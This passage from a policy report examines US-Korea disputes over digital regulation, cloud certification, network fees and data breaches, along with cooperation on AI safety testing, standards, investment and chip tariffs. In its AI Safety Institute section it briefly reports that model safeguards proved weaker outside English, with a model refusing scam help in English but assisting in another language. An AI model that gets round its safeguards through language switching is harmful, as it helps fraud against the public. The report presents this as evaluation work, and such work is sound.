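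AMCHAM objects to similar requirements in Korea's privacy, telecommunications and e-commerce rules. It argues that they come close to breaking the US-Korea free trade agreement, which bars either country from making a service provider open a local office as a condition of doing business. Hiring a local agent costs much less than opening an office, but a small company with only a few Korean customers may still find it not worth the expense.

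Officials reply that the act regulates very little. The ministry describes it as a law mainly for promoting the industry, with binding duties only for high-impact AI, powerful models and the transparency of generative AI, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The low fines and the grace period support that description, but they don't help a company that wants to obey the act and can't tell what it requires.

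### Korean companies have the same complaints

The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large Korean companies, sent the ministry 19 proposed changes in October. *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박, 2026) reports that the federation also wants to separate the duties of developers and service providers. Under its proposal, a company that turns an ordinary AI tool into a high-impact one would take over responsibility for the risk. The California company would probably welcome this.

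The federation's first request was to exempt tools that companies build for their own employees, unless the tools are high-impact. It also fears that the definition of generative AI covers systems that only calculate a score or probability, which would then need labels. It would rather have developers give detailed safety information to their business customers than publish a less detailed version on their websites.

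Questions to the ministry's help desk show how common the confusion is. Of the 461 it had received online by late September, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about high-impact AI, or 71 percent together, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect, and wanted a binding definition in the law or a decree instead of a ministry notice.

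Ha's council has moved in the companies' direction. On 6 November it approved a legislative framework under which ministries should focus on clarifying existing standards for companies instead of adding duties, according to 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The framework also allows for a separate law on AI data centers, which AWS would have reason to welcome if the law shortened the wait for power.

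### Cloud services for public bodies

Korean public bodies may use only cloud services certified under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP). The rule is meant to protect government systems and citizens' data from attacks and foreign access. The program has high, moderate and low security tiers, and all three require data to stay in Korea.

The leading American cloud companies had all obtained low-tier certificates by April 2025. That tier covers public information without personal data, so a provider could host a city's tourism website but not its welfare records. AMCHAM Korea complains that the National Intelligence Service, Korea's spy agency, still left the companies off its list of approved suppliers. The chamber says in one place that they effectively cannot serve the public sector and in another that they are limited to customers such as local governments and schools, but they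 are shut out of the most valuable contracts either way.

AMCHAM wants Korea to accept logical separation for the moderate tier, in which software keeps a government's data apart from other customers' data on shared equipment. Physical separation requires machines that only the government uses. AWS and its American rivals keep prices down by running the same shared systems worldwide, and they lose much of that advantage if they build a separate system for Korean agencies.

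The Korean case for physical separation is that a mistake in shared software could expose many customers at once. Foreign ownership is another concern, because an American court might order an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. Keeping the servers in Korea doesn't fully prevent this. An agency is better protected if it encrypts its data and keeps the only keys, which it could also do with a Korean provider.

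AMCHAM reports that officials are now considering making CSAP voluntary and giving the intelligence service sole authority over security in public clouds. Companies would then need one approval instead of two, but the chamber is worried because its members would depend entirely on the agency that has so far kept them off its list.

The US Trade Representative added a complaint about government purchases of AI infrastructure to its 2026 report on trade barriers. In May 2025, Korea's science ministry had limited bids for GPUs and cloud services to Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). The restriction is a clearer example of discrimination than CSAP, because AWS could not have bid even with a certificate.

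### Maps and personal data

Korea requires government permission to export detailed maps, mainly because North Korea could use them to find military targets. The dispute concerns maps at a scale of 1:5,000, on which one centimeter represents 50 meters. Google applied to export them in 2007, 2016 and 2025, and Apple has also applied. Google argued that it needed the maps to give proper directions in Korea.

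Security officials worried more about what someone could learn by combining the maps with satellite images than about the maps alone. Korean map companies objected that Google would compete with them using taxpayer-funded data without keeping it in Korea. In February 2026 the government approved Google's third request on conditions that included hiding military sites and processing the original data on servers in Korea. AMCHAM's April report has no chapter on maps, which suggests its members now have more pressing problems.

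One of these rules is Korea's privacy law, which limits how a company may use personal data it collected for another purpose. For example, if a shop saves customers' messages to answer complaints, it may be unclear whether it can also use them to train a chatbot. AMCHAM considers the law too vague on this point and approval from the privacy regulator too slow.

The regulator plans to introduce two tools for transferring data abroad, according to BABL AI's *AmCham, Korea Privacy Regulator Push for Stronger Cross-Border Data Rules*. Standard contract clauses would bind a foreign recipient to Korean privacy requirements, and a separate set of rules would let a multinational move data among its own offices. Companies would also have to assess the risks of a transfer. This may be the easiest of the disputes to settle, because many of AMCHAM's members already use similar tools in Europe.

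### Platform bills and network fees

Korean lawmakers have proposed two main types of platform law. One would restrict what dominant platforms can do, such as favoring their own products. The other would protect merchants who sell through platforms by regulating contracts and requiring notice of changes. Merchants do need some protection, because a restaurant that gets most of its orders through one delivery app can't easily refuse a higher commission.

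Lawmakers reintroduced the second type of bill in December 2025. AMCHAM Korea objects that its loosely worded rules would let the KFTC impose penalties of up to 10 percent of sales and intervene in contracts. It wants the Assembly to drop the platform bills and the KFTC to moderate its existing enforcement, which includes surprise office inspections. Apple and Qualcomm have both faced KFTC cases before.

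Supporters answer that the bills would also cover Korean platforms such as Naver and Kakao. AMCHAM replies that the rules would affect American companies disproportionately because they are so prominent in the market. But a law that treats Google and Naver alike is hard to call discriminatory just because both are large. The objection that the bills are vaguely worded is stronger, and Naver could raise it too.

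The argument over network fees concerns payments between internet providers. In most countries, large providers exchange traffic without charging each other. Since 2016, Korea has required the provider that sends the traffic to pay the one that receives it. If a popular video service connects through provider A, and most of its viewers subscribe to provider B, A owes B money for every video those subscribers watch. A therefore has a reason to charge the video service more or to avoid serving it.

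AMCHAM claims that network fees in Korea are up to 100 times as high as in other major markets. But in the example it gives, a streaming platform that left Korea in 2024, evidently Amazon's Twitch, said its network costs were ten times as high there. Some lawmakers have proposed going further and making large content companies pay Korean networks directly.

The network operators argue that a few foreign companies cause much of the traffic and should help pay for the cables, as Naver and Kakao do. But internet customers already pay for those cables every month, largely because they want to watch the videos. In April AMCHAM was still asking for the 2016 rule to be abolished.

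### What the two governments promised in 2025

The joint fact sheet the two governments issued in November 2025 deals mostly with investment and tariffs but includes a clause on digital trade. AMCHAM summarizes it as a commitment to "nondiscriminatory treatment of U.S. firms" in digital laws and policies, including those on network fees and online platforms. The governments also promised to make it easier to send location, reinsurance and personal data across borders, and to support the World Trade Organization's moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions.

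Korea has done the most on data, where it has conditionally approved Google's maps and its privacy regulator has plans for transfers. It has done less on the other subjects. The platform bill returned to the Assembly within about a month of the fact sheet, and the network rule was still in force in April. The US Trade Representative's March report has ten pages on Korea, three more than in 2025.

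AMCHAM reads the clause as a promise to remove the network rule, and argues that keeping the rule would contradict the fact sheet. This reading goes too far if the clause only prohibits discrimination, since Korean content companies also pay network fees. American companies have a much better case under the same clause on the GPU bids. The committee that oversees the free trade agreement is supposed to follow up on these commitments, and it could usefully start by agreeing on what counts as discrimination.

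### The case for sovereign AI

Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, made a serious argument in July for building a national AI industry, though a government that reserves GPU contracts for Korean companies may simply be protecting them from competition. He wrote that a country that leaves the basis of its intelligence entirely to others is helpless if the supply stops, the price rises or the supplier's government changes its policy. The United States and China already treat their own AI as a matter of security, according to 최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*.

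This argument doesn't depend on Korean models being the best. If a tax office can switch to a slightly weaker Korean model within a week, a foreign supplier can't raise its price very far. Korean engineers who have trained a large model themselves can also better judge what a foreign company is selling. Private investors may not fund a Korean model, because the whole country benefits from having a backup while the company that builds it bears the cost.

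The state-backed model project is meant to provide that backup. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and eliminated two of them in January 2026. One was from Naver's cloud subsidiary, whose model the ministry judged insufficiently independent because it used a component from a Chinese model. One of the council's new task forces will test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips, then deploy three services in at least five public or industrial sites.

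"AI for All" is meant to create the users. The government will offer the public a free AI service, open public data to companies and use AI agents in public services. Kim Yong-beom wants the state to take on the early risk and withdraw once the market can support itself. He thinks making, selling and using AI should remain with private companies.

The government could find it difficult to withdraw, because people who get AI for free won't be eager to start paying and the companies that supply it will want the subsidies to continue. The government has not announced a test for deciding when the market is ready. American companies have reason to worry because a free national service would compete with their paid subscriptions, though it could also introduce AI to people who would never have paid for it.

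The goal of sovereign AI justifies paying for Korean models and keeping them in use, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude foreign companies from everything else the state buys. A ministry could require two suppliers for important systems, one of them Korean, and let AWS compete to be the other.

### Who in Korea opposes concessions?

Korean companies are divided by what they sell. The FKI's members would gain from a clearer AI Basic Act as much as American companies would. Korean cloud providers have more to lose from changes to CSAP, because government contracts are one of the few markets where they don't have to compete with AWS on equal terms.

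AMCHAM wants a copyright exception that would let AI developers analyze text and other works without permission from each owner. Copyright holders are the firmest opponents of the chamber's AI proposals, and Korean rights groups want payment. Their grievance is understandable because a model trained on a novelist's books could compete with the novelist. The exception would benefit Korean developers as well as foreign ones.

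Merchants' groups and civic organizations such as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy have campaigned for the platform laws and criticized the government for hesitating under American pressure. Others think the AI Basic Act protects people too little. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party introduced a bill that would extend the high-impact rules to AI that assigns work or manages employees. At an event in Seoul nine days before the roundtable, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticized the act for unclear duties and for lacking adequate procedures to decide who is liable and compensate victims when an AI acts on its own and causes harm (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Clear liability rules would give companies some of the predictability they want, but complying might be expensive.

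## What would cooperation on cybersecurity and AI safety involve?

황 lists strengthening cybersecurity and preparing international standards among the tasks discussed at the roundtable, but no account describes a project. Cybersecurity cooperation usually means that governments and companies warn each other about attackers and fix software flaws before criminals find them. Cooperation on AI safety mostly means testing models together and agreeing on how to measure what they do. Korea's more urgent need is cybersecurity, because three companies well known in Korea suffered serious breaches in 2025.

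### Three breaches in one year

In April 2025 SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile carrier, discovered that intruders had copied SIM data from its servers. A SIM card uses a secret key to identify itself to the network, so a criminal with the right data can try to clone the card. SK Telecom had stored these keys unencrypted. Investigators found malware on 28 servers, some of it dating from 2021. The breach affected 23.2 million users, and the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, fined the company 134.8 billion won ($102 million), according to Lee (2026), in *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine*.

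KT, another big carrier, exposed far fewer people, but thieves took about 243 million won ($183,000) from 368 of its customers. They used unauthorized femtocells, small base stations that normally improve reception indoors, to intercept the codes that confirm mobile payments. The false stations also captured the identifiers of more than 22,000 customers. All of KT's femtocells used the same certificate to identify themselves to the network, so one copied certificate could make a false station look genuine. Investigators also found malware on 94 KT servers and concluded that KT had kept earlier infections from the government. The science ministry held that KT had to let customers cancel their contracts without a fee.

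Coupang, Korea's largest online retailer, reported its breach in November 2025. A former employee in China had gained access to the names, phone numbers and delivery details of about 37.5 million users. When a customer logs in to a site like Coupang's, it issues a digital token signed with a secret key. Anyone with the key can forge tokens and open other people's accounts without a password. The privacy commission blamed "poor management of authentication signing keys and lax access controls", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *S Korea hits Coupang with record fine over e-commerce data leak*.

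Coupang says the breach involved only 3,000 customer records, probably because it counts the records the former employee kept. The commission counts everyone whose data that person could reach.

Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the commission, said the Coupang breach came from weak basic security and oversight rather than a sophisticated attack. Much the same applies to the carriers. Encrypting keys, giving each device its own certificate and canceling a departing employee's access are old practices, and no Korean company needs an American partner to learn them. Better warnings might have helped SK Telecom a little, but security firms abroad had been describing BPFDoor, the main malware used against it, publicly since 2022.

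The government has concentrated on making companies check and report. In October 2025 it announced emergency inspections of about 1,600 computer systems in public bodies, finance and telecommunications. It also wanted investigators to be able to enter a company at signs of hacking, before the company reported it. An amendment due to take effect in September 2026 raised the maximum fine for a large breach from 3 to 10 percent of sales. For a company of Coupang's size, 10 percent would be about 3.6 trillion won ($2.7 billion).

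### How the Coupang fine became a trade quarrel

Coupang does most of its business in Korea, but its headquarters are in Seattle and its shares trade in New York. In February 2026 Trade Minister Yeo Han-koo met members of Congress behind closed doors, and the discussion was mostly about Coupang. Several of the members had only recently heard of the company, which was then lobbying intensely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coupang's Influence Campaign Creates Powerful Washington Allies* (2026).

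The commission announced its fines on 11 June. By then Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that Korea's actions toward American companies were affecting the ability to finalize a tariff agreement. On 1 July the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a staff report, *Closed for Competition* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), which accused Korea of "discriminatory attacks" on American-owned businesses. The committee said Korea had violated the 2025 trade deal.

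Korea's presidential office replied that the committee had given too much weight to Coupang's side, according to Shim (2026), in *How a dispute over e-commerce firm Coupang is testing US-South Korea ties*. Two weeks later the Korean ambassador to Washington flew home for consultations. Korea wanted to keep the dispute separate from its $350 billion investment pledge and its plan for nuclear-powered submarines. But by September the dispute was complicating talks on the next stages of the investment, as Lee (2026) reported in *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*.

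Lee (2026) notes in *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns* that Coupang's total fine was more than four times SK Telecom's. But nearly a third of Coupang's total was for collecting records of what users did on other companies' websites and apps. Its fine for the breach alone was about three times SK Telecom's.

Coupang is also a much bigger company, and relative to sales the regulator fined the two almost equally. Coupang's breach fine was about 1.2 percent of its average annual sales of 36 trillion won, while SK Telecom's was about 1.1 percent of its 2024 sales, excluding subsidiaries. Per affected user, Coupang's fine was still roughly twice as large, at 11,300 won against 5,800.

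The numbers don't resolve every American complaint, since the House committee also objects to coercive investigations. Coupang refused to cooperate with a KFTC inspection because it had received no advance notice, but the Seoul High Court let the inspection go ahead in September. Korean lawmaker Min Byoung-dug told Lee (2026), in *'Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination'*, that Korea was punishing the company for its conduct, not its American ties, and pointed to similar enforcement against Korean companies.

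On 25 November, hours after the roundtable, Fox News quoted a White House official who accused Korea of breaking its promise to treat American technology companies fairly. A State Department official called the KFTC's actions an "assault" on American companies. Raw Story's *South Korea fires back at White House* (2026) reported both remarks and put Coupang's fines at about $688 million. That figure seems to combine three penalties, only one of which is both final at the agency and in force.

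| Reason for the penalty | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 423.6 billion won ($319 million) | In force while Coupang sues |
| Collecting the online records of 11.17 million users | 201.1 billion won ($152 million) | Suspended by a court |
| Conduct in food delivery | About $224 million | Provisional |

The Seoul Administrative Court refused on 5 November to suspend the breach fine, because Coupang could get the money back if it won. Yoon (2026) reported in *Court rejects Coupang's request to suspend execution of breach-related penalty* that the main case had no hearing date. The next day, a different panel of the same court suspended the other privacy fine, as 최 (2026) reported in *법원, '이용자 기록 무단수집' 쿠팡 2000억대 과징금 효력 정지…왜?*.

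The first panel did suspend the commission's corrective orders until 30 days after a ruling in the main case. Those orders would require Coupang to strengthen its safeguards against another breach and notify affected people who aren't members, according to 김 (2026), in *법원, 쿠팡 '개인정보 유출' 4000억대 과징금 '효력 유지'*. The part of the decision that would most improve security is therefore on hold while the two governments argue about the fine.

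The Republicans lost the House in November's elections, so the Judiciary Committee will probably lose interest in January, but the White House can keep up the pressure without it. New American tariffs over alleged overproduction were looming, and the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that they could cover Korean chips and cars. *US politicians misunderstand Coupang's role* (Lee, 2026) reports that Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said in August that he expected such tariffs to stay within the agreed 15 percent ceiling.

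This is a poor basis for cooperation on cybersecurity. If a fine can lead to a tariff threat, Korean regulators may hesitate to fine the next American company that loses customers' data, and American companies may come to see lobbying as cheaper than security.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI models can now find security flaws in large programs and write code to exploit them. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could check their own software. The launch partners included AWS, Apple and Palo Alto Networks, which all later attended the roundtable with Ha. None of the partners named at the launch was Korean.

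Korean companies still benefit when an American partner repairs software that everyone uses, such as an operating system or a web browser. They benefit less where Korea uses its own software. Korean banks and public offices have long made customers install special security programs, and researchers from KAIST and other Korean institutions reported 19 serious vulnerabilities in seven of them in 2025. North Korean hackers have used flaws in such programs to break into Korean organizations. An American company has little reason to use computing time on a Korean banking plug-in, so somebody in Korea needs a capable model to do it. The October 2025 security plan promised to address part of the problem more simply, by phasing out the mandatory programs.

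Korea has the people to use such models well. In August 2025 Team Atlanta, which combined Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. The finalists' systems searched real open-source programs for flaws without human help. Together they found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and found another 18 that nobody had planted. Theori, a security company with offices in both countries, came third. Team Atlanta's work is probably the best existing example of US-Korea cooperation on cybersecurity, and it came from a research contest with public rules and published code.

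If Korea got access to a restricted model, its banks would want to know who could read the results, because a list of their unrepaired security flaws would be valuable to any spy agency. One solution is to run the model on computers that a Korean agency controls and send each flaw directly to the company that can fix it. The two countries would also have to agree on how long to keep a flaw secret. Security researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That may be too long if attackers have similar models, but a hospital that can't easily shut down its systems may need more time.

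### What Palo Alto Networks sells

Palo Alto Networks began with firewalls, which inspect the traffic entering and leaving a company's network. It now also sells software that searches a company's records for signs of an attack, tools for protecting AI models and agents, and the services of Unit 42, its team of investigators. In 2026 it completed its purchase of CyberArk, whose products control passwords, keys and the accounts of employees with special access.

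CyberArk's products are the most relevant to the Korean breaches. A company could use them to record who has a signing key, replace the key regularly and revoke a former employee's access. They would have helped less with KT's shared certificate, which was a design mistake in the network.

Unit 42 says it simulated a ransomware attack in which AI helped at every stage, and went from break-in to stolen data in 25 minutes. In its real cases from 2024, the typical time was about two days. It is believable that AI speeds up attacks, but the company designed the test and sells defenses against such attacks. A laboratory exercise also leaves out much of what slows real criminals, such as not knowing which data is worth stealing.

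Adding security software can also give attackers another way in. In April 2024, hackers exploited a serious flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls before the company had a fix ready. A Korean buyer should ask how fast the company fixes its products and whether it will let Korean researchers test them.

### Korea's AI Safety Institute

Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government research body, and the AI Basic Act now gives it a legal basis. It evaluates models, studies risks and works with similar institutes abroad. Kim Myung-joo, its first director, described it as a partner for companies rather than a regulator. It can therefore tell a developer that a model is unsafe but can't order the model's withdrawal.

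The institute started small, with plans for about 30 staff, while its British counterpart has well over 100 technical staff. A team of 30 can't examine every important model, so it has good reason to share the work with other countries and to specialize in what it can do better than they can, above all testing in Korean.

In December 2025 the science ministry announced the results of a safety evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, tested whether the model gave harmful answers or helped with dangerous subjects such as weapons. The model did better than Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model from the French company Mistral. The result is modest because both foreign models were already old and Kakao's model was too small to pose the most serious risks. But Kakao agreed to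 let a public body test its model and publish the results, which is a useful precedent for larger Korean models.

Korea was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have tested the same models in ten languages, including Korean, and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. For example, a model might refuse to help with a scam in English but agree to in another language. A later exercise tested whether AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, leaked sensitive data or assisted with fraud and hacking.

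The Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI still tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and the name now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

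The Korean and American institutes agreed to work together in 2025. They can cooperate fairly easily on measurement, because both need reliable tests whatever their governments think about regulation. For example, CAISI, the American institute, could share its methods for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and the Korean institute could repeat the tests in Korean and on Korean software. They are more likely to disagree about what should happen when a model does badly on a test.

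### What it means to meet an international AI standard

An international standard is a document in which experts from many countries agree on how to do or measure something. National bodies, including the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards and the American National Standards Institute, vote on it. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or customer requires it. Korea hosted an international summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025.

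The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023. It covers how an organization manages AI. Suppose a Korean company with 100 employees makes software that ranks job applicants and wants a certificate to show to foreign customers. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company decides which products and departments the certificate will cover, and who is responsible for them.
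2. It assesses what could go wrong, including harm to the applicants. It then chooses safeguards, using the standard's list of 38 controls, and explains any it leaves out.
3. It runs the system for a while, keeps records and audits itself.
4. An outside certification body reads the documents, then interviews staff and checks whether they do what the documents describe.
5. The company corrects any failures and receives a certificate, usually for three years, with a shorter audit every year.

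ISO does not issue certificates. A separate accreditation body checks that the certifiers are competent, and agreements between accreditation bodies help a certificate issued in Seoul be accepted in Chicago.

The auditor would ask, for instance, whether the company had tested its software for bias against women and what it did about the results, but would not normally run the software on a thousand applications to see whom it rejects. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a mediocre model. AWS obtained certification for several of its AI services in 2024, which is evidence of how it manages those services but not of the safety of everything customers build with them.

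UL Solutions works mainly on products. Its laboratories test whether a battery catches fire or a machine shocks someone, and a product that passes can carry the UL mark. A related nonprofit writes many of the standards, including UL 3300 for robots that work around people in homes and shops. Testing such a robot includes checking that it stops safely when something goes wrong.

This fits Korea's physical AI project well. Korean robot makers that want to sell in the United States will often need a safety mark from an American-recognized laboratory, because US workplace rules require one for much electrical equipment. UL Solutions could help them find problems while the design is still easy to change. AI makes the testing harder, since a software update can change how a certified robot behaves. It would help if the two countries agreed on which updates require a new test.

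### Safer products or easier sales?

People who see standards mainly as a way to reduce risk have some evidence. The British government says that organizations with its basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, make 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful companies are more likely to seek the certificate, so the true effect is surely smaller. But the scheme requires measures, such as installing updates promptly, that are known to stop common attacks.

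Korea's experience with security certification is less encouraging. SK Telecom, KT and Coupang all held Korean certificates for information security management when they were breached. The auditors evidently missed the unencrypted SIM keys and badly managed signing keys, or didn't insist on fixing them. ISO/IEC 42001 relies on similar audits.

The case that standards mainly ease market access rests partly on their supporters' stated aims. CAISI's instructions mention foreign regulation directly, and AMCHAM put certification and regulatory alignment among the themes of its July forum. UL Solutions also has a financial interest, since it earns money from each test. World Trade Organization rules direct countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so an American company that already meets such a standard can use those rules to argue against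 an extra Korean requirement.

Easier access is a reasonable aim. If Korean and American robot makers can sell in both countries after passing a single test, they save money and buyers get more choice. It becomes a problem when a government accepts a certificate in place of a check that the certificate doesn't cover. For example, a hospital buying an AI system to read X-rays needs to know how many tumors it misses in Korean patients, and a certificate for good management doesn't show that.

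ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore likely to help sales more than safety, at least for companies that were already careful. Shared tests of models and robots have a better chance of reducing risk, because a product can fail them. The Korean institute and CAISI could start by running a public set of Korean-language tests on American and Korean models and publishing both passes and failures.

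## How does the meeting fit what the two governments have agreed?

Neither AMCHAM nor Ha had the power to commit the United States or Korea to anything, but the two governments had already dealt with most of the roundtable's agenda. In October 2025 they signed a technology deal, which contains most of the AI terms. About two weeks later they reached a trade and investment settlement, which contains the money and the tariff threats. In mid-November 2026 they joined several other countries in a declaration on protecting AI technology.

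### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during President Trump's visit to Korea in October 2025. Ha, then the presidential secretary for AI, was due to attend, according to Financial News' *Republic of Korea and United States to Strengthen Cooperation in Emerging Technologies* (2025). He presumably knew the terms well when he met the American companies a year later.

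The two governments agreed to coordinate AI exports, protect sensitive technology more strictly and have their AI institutes work on measurement and standards, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also describes plans for datasets ready for AI developers to use. The deal covers chips mainly as the hardware in AI exports, and the governments left chip tariffs to the trade settlement.

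None of these terms is legally binding, and neither government committed any money (McKenzie, 2025, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*). Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, who once worked on science agreements at the State Department, told McKenzie that new projects might need a full proposal and review in each country, so results could take years. The two countries also have an older, formal science agreement, which they extended for ten years in 2023.

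Korea's science ministry planned to draw up a roadmap through the countries' joint science committee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'*. In February 2026, almost four months after the signing, the two countries agreed to launch a working group, MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) reported. Donovan's forecast looks about right so far.

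The White House said it would work with Korean officials to remove "barriers to innovative data hosting architectures", which could matter a good deal to AWS. The phrase could cover Korea's requirement that clouds for more sensitive government data run on physically separate machines. But it names no particular rule, so Korea could change very little and still claim to have complied.

### The $350 billion pledge

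Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) divides this into $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other sectors, including energy, chips and AI. Korean companies had separately announced another $150 billion in investments. The United States cut its tariff on Korean cars from 25 to 15 percent and set a 15 percent rate for most other goods.

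The investment memorandum, which the governments signed on 14 November 2025, creates no legally binding rights or duties. Korea can refuse to pay for a project, but the US president can then put tariffs of any size on Korean goods, so a refusal could easily cost Korea more than the project would.

A committee under the US commerce secretary consults Korea and recommends projects to the president, who then picks them. Korea then has at least 45 business days before it must pay. It never has to pay more than $20 billion a year, so paying the full $200 billion will take at least ten years. The commitments, however, are due by 19 January 2029, the day before Trump's term ends.

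The memorandum also has a formula for dividing a project's income. If Korea puts $10 billion into a project with a 20-year life, at 5 percent interest, it is due $500 million of its capital and $500 million in interest in the first year. The two countries split the project's cash equally until each has received $1 billion, and after that the United States takes 90 percent. If the project pays out $2.2 billion that year, Korea gets $1.02 billion and the United States gets $1.18 billion, before taxes. If it pays out only $1.5 billion, Korea gets $750 million and has to wait for the other $250 million.

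The United States takes its half without having to put up cash. Under the memorandum, it helps with land, water, power, permits and finding customers. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reports that Korean opposition lawmakers argue the government is rushing money into American projects without enough protection against poor returns and cost overruns. They have a good case, given the formula. Korea does have some protection, because the committee is supposed to recommend only commercially reasonable projects, and the two sides have to discuss a fairer split if Korea seems unlikely to recover its money within 20 years.

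The first project is a gas-fired power plant in Encinal, Texas, for AI data centers. Seoul selected it on 22 September (Choi, 2026, *Seoul selects first US investment project under $200b agreement*), and by early October Korea had paid in $2.4 billion, or 1.2 percent of the $200 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the plant's total cost at $22.3 billion and its capacity at 6,472 MW, slightly more than the 6.3 GW the Korean government has promised to its own southwestern chip cluster.

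### What Korea got on chip tariffs

The chip clause in the fact sheet is weaker than the one for cars. The United States agreed to a number for cars, but for chips it only said that it intends to give Korea terms "no less favorable" than it gives in a future deal that Washington judges to cover at least as much chip trade as Korea's.

Korean officials took this to mean that Korea would do no worse than Taiwan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Auto Tariffs Cut to 15% May Be Retroactive from November 1*. Stan (2026) points out in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* that equal treatment isn't an exemption. If TSMC earned lower duties by building factories in Arizona, for instance, Samsung would probably have to build in America too to get the same terms.

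The administration is using two tariff laws. Section 232 allows tariffs on particular products, including chips, for national security, while Section 301 allows tariffs on a country for unfair trade practices. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, including the one behind the general 15 percent rate, so the administration has been rebuilding that rate under Section 301. By October it had imposed 12.5 percent on Korea over imports made with forced labor.

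In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Samsung and SK hynix that they would face chip tariffs unless they built more in the United States, according to The Korea Daily's *US semiconductor tariffs* (2026). Seoul confirmed that chip investment was part of its talks with Washington. In *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans*, Wang (2026) links the tariff talks directly to the two companies' decisions about where to build.

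The morning after the roundtable, Korean newspapers reported on a new American study of industrial overproduction. *美 "삼성·SK하이닉스 D램 지배력, 정부 지원 결과"…호남 반도체 증설 정조준* (이, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative attributed Samsung and SK hynix's strength in memory to state support and warned that the southwestern cluster could lead to a glut. Ha had just presented the plans for that cluster to American companies.

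The proposed remedy would bring the total tariff on Korean goods to 15 percent, and the trade office warned that it could rise to 25 percent if talks didn't ease its concerns about chips. But the new tariff wouldn't apply to chips or cars, because Section 232 already covers them, and the proposal also leaves out IT equipment (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*). The tariff would therefore fall on other Korean exporters, even though the dispute is largely about memory chips.

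President Lee answered on 29 November that governments everywhere now do more to help their companies compete, including by providing infrastructure (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). He also argued that the real problem was a shortage of chips, with prices soaring (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*).

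Lee is right about the present market, but the American warning of a glut is about the 2030s, when the new fabs would open. That warning is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's demand that the same companies build more in the United States, since a new fab adds to a glut wherever it is. A 25 percent tariff would also fit poorly with the memorandum, in which Washington said it intends to keep the 2025 tariff terms as long as Korea pays for its investments.

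### The talks in San Francisco

On 16 November, nine days before the roundtable, Second Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, in San Francisco. The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026) gives the Korean foreign ministry's account. Kim explained the AI Basic Act and Korea's plans for chips, data centers and physical AI, and described efforts to match Korean companies with foreign partners. Helberg asked about both subjects and proposed that Korean and US companies collaborate more.

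The two governments agreed to encourage business cooperation in the same three fields as the megaprojects. Ha's meeting was the sort of contact they had in mind, though there is no sign that either government arranged it. They announced no project or sum of money, and agreed to keep talking.

Kim Jina also asked for American help with Korea's investments in the United States, especially in making business travel dependable. In September 2025, US immigration officers detained more than 300 Korean workers at a battery plant site in Georgia. Starting up a factory is hard if the engineers who know the machines may not be able to enter the country.

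### Exporting AI together

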